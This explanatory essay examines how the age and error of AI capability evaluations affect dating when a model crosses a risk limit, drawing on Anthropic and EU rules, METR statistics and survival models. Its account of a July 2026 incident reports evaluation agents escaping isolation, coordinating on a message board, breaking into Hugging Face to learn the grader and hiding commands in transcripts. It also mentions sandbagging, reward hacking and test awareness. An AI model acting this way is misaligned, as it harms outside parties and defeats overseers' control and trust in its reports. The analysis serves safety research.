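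That limit applies only to the description. A report must include each model's evaluations and their results, but Anthropic sets no maximum age for the evaluations. A model's release-day score could appear in one report after another, so readers need the date of the test as well as the date of the report to know how old a score is. Version 2.2 was stricter in this respect because it called for a new full assessment after six months of accumulated enhancements.

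Even the 30-day gap has drawn criticism. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that it would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The gap had already left out one new model, Claude Opus 5, which was released after the coverage date, as *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* points out.

Anthropic has two rules for publishing a risk analysis between reports. One applies when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The other requires publication within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed. Neither rule explicitly covers a released model that has improved because someone built a better harness for it.

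New releases bring new tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, appeared on 1 September, 18 days after the August report. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anyone following Anthropic's newest model therefore had a new result within weeks, but a test of a successor is at best indirect evidence about an older model still on the market.

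A test schedule tied to releases also slows down when releases do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may well reduce risk, but it also removes occasions for release-day tests while outsiders keep improving the tools around existing models. The periodic reports therefore matter more during a pause.

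Some information arrives without a schedule. Anthropic has begun to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also committed it to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says they have started work. People inside the company could notice a change months before the next report, but they would still need a new test to turn what they noticed into a score.

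### When the limit itself changes

The limits can also change between tests. One limit in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this limit, but said that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

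Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that limit. Williams and Freund explain that a more demanding one replaced it, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified the new definition in April and revised it again in July. Anthropic no longer has to apply the old definition, so anyone who wants to date the crossing of the original limit would have to apply that definition to later models themselves.

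Anthropic's earlier policy also gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a limit, because reaching a higher limit could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy. The new version weakens the incentive by making fewer consequences automatic, but the company still chooses the test dates, interprets the results and defines the limit. An outsider therefore needs to know which version of the policy a crossing date refers to.

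### What the EU code adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general models. Companies that sign it choose many of their own test dates, but must explain in advance what will prompt a test.

They do this by naming trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, a larger inference budget or a new affordance (a tool or permission the model can use). Heron's company might rerun its automated hacking tests every time it connects Heron to a new tool. Harnesses built by outsiders are harder to cover, because the company may not know they exist.

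Lighter tests are likely to be noisier than full ones, and frequent noisy tests led to many false alarms for Plover. A false alarm does less damage here, because a worrying result leads to a deeper assessment before anyone has to record a crossing. A light test that misses a real change is more dangerous, because it makes an old result look current.

The code also requires a company to divide each risk into tiers and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This goes further than the informal forecasts in Anthropic's version 2.2, because somebody can later compare a range of dates with what happened. But the estimate is about the company's models as a group, so it doesn't give a date for Heron.

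Between full assessments, companies must monitor their released models and take serious incidents into account. Their findings may require them to broaden the assessment or repeat it in full. This is a sensible way to find danger, but it makes test dates depend on the risk being measured.

Measure 7.6 covers updates to the Model Report, the document in which a company explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, additional tools, more inference compute, new uses, serious incidents or near misses, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. If the update is needed because the company deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

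A company must also provide an update for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will be out in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

The exemption for unchanged models is the weak point. A company can easily check that it has left the weights and built-in tools alone, but it needs a test to know whether skilled users are getting more out of the model than they did six months ago. If it takes "unchanged" to mean "we changed nothing", the exemption lets it carry the last result forward indefinitely. The duty to monitor released models should prevent that reading, provided the company monitors for better harnesses as well as misuse.

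| Rule | Regular interval | How long a result can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy (2023) | Three months | About three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Six months, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | About seven months, including the next round of testing |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Three to six months between reports | About seven months for the report, with no stated limit for the tests in it |
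| EU code, a company's most capable models | Six months between updates | Six months, or longer under an exemption |
| EU code, a company's other models | None | Until another trigger applies |

The code also calls for a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment and for abilities the tests failed to draw out, the same two problems Anthropic's buffer had to cover. The company also chooses the size of the margin.

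Older models get the least attention under the European rules. Once Heron's company releases a clearly better model, Heron may no longer count among the company's most capable, and it would no longer get an update every six months. It can still stay on the market for years, and a harness written for its successor may work on Heron too. Under Anthropic's policy, Heron would appear in every Risk Report while it was publicly deployed, though possibly with the score from its release day.

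## How wrong a single evaluation can be

Heron's score of 46 may already have been wrong on day 120, before it could go out of date. In the Plover example, each test had a random error of 3 points and sometimes a shortfall of 2, with no explanation of either. Real errors come from the tasks the testers happened to choose, luck in individual runs, the software around the model, the grading, and the model's reaction to being tested. Some of these raise a score as often as they lower it, but others mostly lower it, and more testing of the same kind does not remove those errors.

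### The choice of tasks

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all the tasks that testers could have written, and they pick n of them independently. The share it solves in the test then has a standard error of

√(p(1−p)/n).

With 50 tasks and a success rate p of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If Heron's score of 46 were a percentage of 50 tasks, it would mean 23 successes, and two more would have put Heron at the limit of 50. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 tasks.

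The formula assumes that tasks are unrelated, but testers often write several versions of the same task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, has a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. A model that cannot use a particular tool may fail every task in the family that needs it, so the fifth failure adds little information to the first.

When tasks come in families of m and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m−1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated tasks. For fifty tasks in ten families of five, a correlation of 0.5 triples the variance and raises the standard error to about 12 points. The fifty tasks are then about as informative as 17 unrelated ones. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single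 tasks.

### The test setup

Much larger errors can come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%.

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model using the standard harness carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The adapted run cost about $19,000 and the standard run about $26,000, so a bigger budget can't explain the higher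 score.

Suppose the limit on this benchmark had been 90%. OpenAI's models had crossed it by 3 September with the adapted harness, but still hadn't in November with the standard one. The standard score rose by 7.6 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, about a quarter of the gap between the two harnesses for the newer model.

OpenAI had found the problem because an earlier score looked implausible. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's researchers say they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the score. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests support the finding. A low score on a test of dangerous skills might look plausible, and then nobody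 would have the same reason to check the settings.

Thirty points is probably not typical. ARC-AGI-3 involves long games in which memory matters a lot, and it doesn't measure a dangerous skill. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with new evaluation software and a changed set of tasks, most results stayed within the old confidence intervals. That is only mildly reassuring, because those intervals were very wide.

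### Grading and behaviour under test

Grading can also be wrong. If the answer key contains a wrong answer, a model that solves the question correctly gets no credit. On a 50-question test, each such mistake lowers the score by 2 percentage points.

Wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most. If the key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a model that can solve every question loses 4 points, while one that can solve half of them loses only about 2. The testers may not discover the errors until a model is good enough to answer those questions correctly.

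Grading can also make a score too high. A model may reach the pass mark in a way the testers did not intend, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR looks for such runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the score. Any hack they miss counts as a success.

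The model may also notice that it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this result and warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

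The 96% can't be converted into an error in points, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. If it does act on it, its score will probably make it look too safe. It might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's figure doesn't show that the model did either, but it makes it hard to assume that the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

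### METR's confidence intervals

METR's time horizon is one of the few widely used measures of AI capability with published confidence intervals, and its analysts have examined the errors in unusual detail. METR gives models software tasks and, for most of them, also times skilled people doing the same work. It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

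Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two intervals overlap from 5.3 hours to 20 hours 25 minutes, although METR changed its tasks and corrected its analysis between the estimates.

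METR computes these intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Drawing whole families first accounts for the relatedness of tasks within a family.

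The upper ends are so high because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test is nearly saturated, so it barely distinguishes between the strongest models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

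Suppose the limit is 12 hours and the best models' horizons double every six months, slightly faster than the trend Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025. An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon then makes the interval for the crossing date about 22 months wide. Models would have passed 12 hours about 15 months before Opus 4.6 if its horizon was really 66 hours, or would pass it about seven months after Opus 4.6 if its horizon was 5.3 hours.

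On any scale, dividing the error in the score by the rate of growth gives the error in the date. A released model with fixed weights may improve more slowly than the frontier, and the same error in its score would then make its crossing date even less certain.

METR's interval covers the choice of tasks and luck in the attempts, but not the choices in the analysis. Several of those lower the estimate for Opus 4.6:

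| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Shift in the 12-hour crossing, with a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | None |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h | 2.5 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.4 months later |
| Correcting for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 3.9 months later |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls by a quarter even though it is credited with successes it did not have. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to slope gently to accommodate those failures. A gentle slope keeps the curve above 50% for longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A better performance can therefore produce a lower score, which no model of the form W = X + error allows for.

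The private-task estimate shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Most of the fall comes from leaving out a small group of public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Even so, leaving those tasks out would have been a reasonable choice before anyone saw the results.

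The last row comes from SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which corrects for noise in the measured task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Such noise tends to make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are. To correct for it, the analyst adds more noise to the task lengths, records how the estimated horizon changes, and extends that trend back to zero noise. METR treats the result cautiously and cannot rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

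Other corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR usually times only the people who finish a task, so the average leaves out those who struggled and gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. With a six-month doubling time, that would bring every crossing forward by two to three months. Nobody yet knows whether the combined error in the human times makes the horizons too long or too short.

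The same reanalysis separates random error from shared error. Including the uncertainty in each task's human time widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%. A shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about seven months at a six-month doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data can therefore give a fairly reliable rate of progress but leave the date of any particular crossing uncertain by more than half a year.

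Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AIs, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are about as difficult as tasks that take 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so this matters less for a limit of 12 hours than for one of 10 minutes.

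### Which errors are classical

Corrections for noisy measurements usually assume that the error is classical and independent from one test to the next. Some parts of an evaluation's error fit that assumption much better than others.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | Does it recur at the next test? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual runs | Up or down | No |
| Choice of tasks | Up or down | Yes, if the testers reuse the tasks |
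| Weak elicitation | Too low | Yes, until the setup improves |
| Wrong answer keys | Too low, especially for strong models | Yes, until somebody corrects them |
| Missed reward hacks | Too high | Possibly |
| Behaviour under test | Makes the model look safer | Probably |

Task-sampling error is close to classical if the testers draw new tasks each time, although its spread varies with the true success rate. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 points at a true rate of 50%, 4 points at 90% and zero at 100%. If the testers reuse the same 50 tasks, most of the error carries over from one test to the next, as in the extreme case for Plover.

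Weak elicitation makes an evaluation understate what a model can do, since a tester can fail to draw out an ability but can hardly draw out one that isn't there. This error may grow with capability, because a model that can work for days loses more from a harness with poor memory than one that gives up after ten minutes. Evaluators also tend to use the best methods of their time, so all the models they test around the same time may share the same shortfall.

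Sandbagging would probably grow with capability too, since a model must recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it. The error caused by a mistake in the analysis can also depend on capability. Until March 2026, a fault in METR's curve-fitting raised its estimates of strong models' 50% horizons and tended to lower those for weak models. Correcting it reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

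### What goes wrong in the correction

Classical noise in the scores pulls the estimate of γ, the link between capability and the hazard, towards zero. Analysts usually correct for this by estimating how much of the spread in the scores is noise and scaling γ up accordingly. But if testers draw out only 80% of every system's true capability, the scores are closer together than the true values, so each point of score appears to matter more than it does. If γ is really 0.07, the analyst will estimate it as 0.0875. Random noise could happen to pull that estimate back down to 0.07, and correcting for the noise would then move a correct estimate back up to 0.0875.

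Poor elicitation does little harm as long as the hazard limit, the scores and the elicitation method stay consistent with each other, because a score limit derived from badly elicited scores suits other badly elicited scores. It does harm when a better team tests the next model and the company applies the old limit and the old γ to that team's results.

A shortfall that grows with capability can be worse. Imagine a system with a true capability of 60 that scores only 50 because it holds back, in a group with an average score of 40. Regression calibration, a common correction, replaces each score with a prediction of the true value, which pulls unusual scores towards the average. If the analyst believes that a fifth of the variation in scores is noise, the prediction for this system is 48. The correction moves the estimate further from the true value, and further below any limit between 50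 and 60, which the system has already crossed.

An equal shortfall in every score leaves γ unchanged, because the baseline absorbs it. But tests run around the same time may share a shortfall that older tests do not. Because Heron's clock counts days since release, the calculation for day 200 may compare a system tested in 2024 with one tested in 2026, after two years of improvements in harnesses. Suppose that, of the three systems with true capabilities of 60, 50 and 40, the strongest was tested with an old harness that lowered its score by ten points. Its calculated chance of being the one with the incident falls from 57% to 40%, the same as that of the system at 50.

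Measuring time by calendar date would help only if all the scores in use came from tests with the same setup. Carry-forward makes this less likely because it mixes old and new scores at any given time. Averaging over more models doesn't reduce a shared error either. With 20 models, averaging reduces an independent error of 3 points to 0.7 but leaves a shared error of 3 points unchanged.

### What repeated runs can reveal

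Correcting for noise requires an estimate of it, and the obvious way to get one is to run the test again. METR launches six independent runs of each task. In its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks like these, and the model has an even chance of passing each mixed one. Repeating the test on the same tasks would give scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points. But the standard error of a single run is 7 points, because a different choice of 50 tasks would include different numbers of sure successes and sure failures. An analyst who took the 4 points as the full error would correct for only a third of the variance.

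Repeating the same tasks also reduces the error less than adding unrelated tasks does. Averaging six runs of those 50 tasks reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 6.0 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 5.8. A single run of 100 unrelated tasks would reduce it to 5.0.

Repeating an evaluation can reveal only the error from whatever changes between runs. Testers can estimate the error from task choice by using fresh tasks, or by splitting the existing ones into halves that share no task families and comparing the results. A second group of graders can expose disagreements in marking, but not an error in an answer key that both groups use. Running the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness again would not reveal the missing 30 points. If a model holds back whenever a task looks like a test, it may do so in every repeat, so very consistent scores are no evidence that it is showing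 its full ability.

To compensate for weak elicitation, testers can try several harnesses and keep the best result, which is closer to what a skilled user would do. But this tends to push the score too high, because the best result is usually partly due to luck. If five harnesses are equally good, run-to-run luck on the same 50 tasks raises the best score by nearly 5 points on average. METR avoids this by choosing its harness on one small set of tasks and taking the score from a larger, separate set. That score is a fair estimate of what the model does with that harness, but a skilled user with a better harness may still get better results from the model.

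## What an incident does to the record: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In Heron's file, the incident is a single "Yes" on day 310. A real incident is harder to enter because somebody has to decide which system failed, when it failed and which score was current at the time. Enough is public about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to try to make those decisions.

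### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task and tools. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but it had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

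According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the activity in the incident. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Since May, agents had been using an internal software service as a message board and as a way to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to do both. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

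Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

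Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, when the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because agents were attacking its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff linked their agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

### One incident or seven hundred

Counting each agent as a system at risk gives about 700 events, but agents running the same model in the same setup have the same X. The Cox model assigns them equal hazards whatever the value of γ, so which of them has an event first gives no information about γ. The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO".

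Counting models instead gives at most two events, and they are not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. One Sol agent reproduced a technique that the internal model's agents had already used, and another used a credential from the message board. It is unclear whether Sol would have broken in without that help. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access at OpenAI with material that earlier agents had left behind. The Cox model cannot represent this influence between systems, because it makes each system's hazard depend only on that system's own X and a shared baseline.

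The hazard also depends on the setup a model runs in. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products could cut the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. If γ is 0.07, a hundredfold change in the hazard corresponds to 66 points of capability. Sol as customers use it and Sol as OpenAI tested it in July therefore need separate entries in the record.

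Two companies with equally capable models could also have very different incident rates if one set more tasks that its model couldn't solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

### When the clock starts and stops

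Heron's count of days starts at a model's release, but OpenAI never released the internal model that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in came four days into the count if it starts when cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, or up to ten weeks in if it starts when training began in May or June.

The event needs a definition as well. Heron's definition requires an attacker who uses the model, and no human attacker directed these agents, so the July break-in would not count. An analyst who counts unauthorised access by the agents themselves can choose among several dates in the accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI:

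| Possible event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first message between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | 26 May | 14 |
| Agents gain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI | 26 June | 45 |
| Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | 60 |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July | 65 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to it | 20 July | 69 |

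OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in. The June event affects the file more. If it counts as an incident, the internal model's first incident came 15 days before it broke into Hugging Face, and an analysis of first incidents would exclude the later break-in.

The last two dates concern discovery. An analyst who finished the record on 18 July would have included the break-in but not linked it to the model responsible. For a system that gains a point of capability a month, a nine-day delay hardly matters, but discovery can take much longer. Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the earliest was in April. It had therefore gone unnoticed for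 at least 82 days, during which the model involved would have counted as free of incidents.

Using the discovery date can also attach the wrong score to an incident. Suppose Heron's break-in happens on day 310 but isn't discovered until day 330. On day 320, staff notice odd behaviour and run a more thorough test, which gives 65. An analyst who dates the incident by its discovery pairs it with the 65 instead of the 57 that was current when it happened. With γ at 0.07, the extra eight points multiply Heron's tickets by 1.75. The analyst has used information from after the event, which is not allowed in a Cox model.

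### The last evaluation before the break-in

The break-in happened during the evaluation meant to measure the models' hacking ability. A score from earlier, properly isolated agents would not have reflected what these agents could do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

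A score from the July run could also be too high because agents could produce flags without exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring program would have accepted them. If the agents had submitted such flags for all 198 unsolved tasks, the score would have been 22 percentage points too high.

The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained disguised commands, although the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. These problems make the details less certain, but the link to OpenAI is solid because both companies found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations.

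### What happens to the scores afterwards

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down work with the internal model's family except for one version, which it found and stopped six days later. A model used for such a short time would get at most one score if it were tested every six months.

Patients who have the event early also tend to have short records. Campbell, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a time-varying covariate model and a joint model*, studied blood levels of tacrolimus, a drug that helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney. Patients who developed harmful antibodies against the new kidney had a median of 17 drug readings and 12 months of follow-up, compared with 26 readings and 48 months for the others.

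Suppose two AI systems both score 41 on release day. One gains three points a month and the other gains one. The faster system has an incident at month 5, when their true capabilities are 56 and 46. With γ at 0.07, its risk of an incident at that point was twice the slower system's, but the record still shows 41 for both. If the company then withdraws the faster system, it never runs the month 6 test that would have revealed that system's faster growth.

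Other information arrives all at once after the event. OpenAI built its new test and reviewed millions of past runs, and Anthropic reviewed 141,006. Such efforts tend to find more than routine testing does. If an analyst uses the new results to fill gaps in the record from before the incident, systems with incidents will look more capable partly because people examined them more closely.

Later scores may also measure a different system. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market, but OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and began requiring automated monitoring of models' reasoning during tests with tools. A change in Sol's score after July could therefore come from the new test conditions.

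The break-in also interrupted the records of models that had played no part in it. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym throughout the company on 20 July, so those models could no longer get new scores on it, and carry-forward would keep using their old ones. This differs from an ordinary medical study, where the clinic can keep taking the other patients' blood pressure after one patient has a heart attack.

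### Tests that somebody had a reason to order

Both Anthropic's former policy and the EU code allow for extra tests when something looks wrong. Similarly, the kidney patients had antibody tests both at set intervals and "when clinically indicated". A doctor who suspected antibodies might also raise the dose of tacrolimus, so a later drug reading could be high because the patient was already doing badly.

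The date of a test can itself be evidence about a system's capability. Suppose 10% of deployed systems have had a large jump in capability since their last test. Staff notice 60% of these jumps and order an extra test for those systems, as well as for 5% of the systems that haven't jumped. Before anyone has seen the score, a system with an extra test has a 57% chance of having jumped, compared with 4.5% for a system without one.

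An old score is therefore somewhat more reliable at a company whose staff watch for changes, because they would probably have ordered a new test if something had happened. If nobody is watching, the chance of a jump stays at 10%. Watchful staff also find crossings sooner. If they test Plover at month 10.5, they record its crossing six weeks earlier than they would on the six-monthly schedule, so Plover seems to have become dangerous faster than an identical model tested only on schedule.

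But the absence of a new test is reassuring only if staff act on warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A quiet month is therefore weaker evidence of safety if it came before that change than if it came after.

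### When dates and readings are both uncertain

Doctors find antibodies only by testing, so the dates when antibodies appear are interval-censored. Tacrolimus readings are also very noisy. Campbell and colleagues studied the two problems together. Among their 538 real patients, carry-forward gave a hazard ratio of 0.80 per unit of tacrolimus. A joint model, which estimates the drug's trajectory and the hazard together, gave 0.64 per unit of a patient's underlying level.

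Nobody knows the true value for real patients, so they also simulated 200 sets of 300 patients under each of several conditions. The true coefficient was −0.50, meaning that each extra unit cut the risk by 39%. The average estimates were:

| Antibody tests | Noise in drug readings | Carry-forward | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual clinic schedule | None | −0.33 | −0.52 |
| Usual clinic schedule | High | −0.18 | −0.54 |
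| Every three years | None | −0.26 | −0.56 |
| Every three years | High | −0.18 | −0.64 |

With noisy readings, carry-forward made the drug look less than half as protective as it was (−0.18 means a 16% lower risk per unit). In simulations with noisy readings, antibody tests every three years and no true association, it also found an association 23% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Attenuation alone would not cause these false positives. One possible cause is that the simulated drug levels fell over time on average, so a badly estimated baseline could make the drug appear to affect the risk.

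Missing half of the antibody tests at random made almost no difference. That is encouraging for AI developers who skip a test because of a staff shortage, but not for those who skip tests of models that seem safe, because those gaps depend on the risk.

The comparison favours the joint model, since Campbell and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of model. They also made the simulated risk depend on a patient's lasting level, while the readings drifted over time. Carry-forward therefore missed the true coefficient even when the readings had no noise. If an AI system's risk depends on what it can do today, carry-forward may do better than it did in this simulation.

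With three-yearly tests and noisy readings, the joint model's coefficient was much closer to the truth than carry-forward's, but it got the direction of the baseline hazard wrong, which matters more for crossing dates. Whenever the time since the transplant quadrupled, the true baseline hazard halved, while the joint model's estimate rose by 23%. An analyst who used that baseline to date the crossing of a hazard limit could be badly wrong.

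One advantage AI developers have over the clinic is that their logs can date an incident long after it happened. OpenAI dated the main steps of the July break-in to the minute, and Anthropic found its April incident by reading old transcripts. Incidents are harder to date this precisely when an attacker runs an open model on private computers and the developer has no logs.

### Hazard models that count turns

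Researchers have fitted hazard models to thousands of events in language models, but only over very short time spans. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 questions. When a model answered correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages designed to talk it out of the answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and the data covered 36,951 turns of conversation.

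Given two conversations, their Cox models identified the one that would fail first about 86% of the time. Accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure, were right about 87% of the time. They also predicted the probability of failure much more accurately, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. This was partly because some effects changed during a conversation, while the standard Cox model keeps each coefficient constant. If γ also changes over months of deployment, a single estimate of it would be misleading.

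Some of the advantage may instead arise because the accelerated failure time models used summaries of whole conversations. If those summaries ran up to the point of failure, they would partly reveal when it happened.

A sudden change of subject between messages raised the hazard, but a large total change over the conversation lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt. The models that withstood many changes may also have been more confident in the answer from the start, and so less likely to fail.

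Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Their agents could take one point at any of 20 steps or get two by waiting until the end. In 84,540 runs with eight LLMs, about one agent in six took the early reward. They analyzed when agents gave in using a hazard model with a separate baseline for each step and fixed effects for the LLM and the experimental conditions. Seeing what other agents did had almost no effect on how often agents gave in, whereas messages from other agents were central to the attack at Hugging Face. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that their experiment is not a substitute for real deployment.

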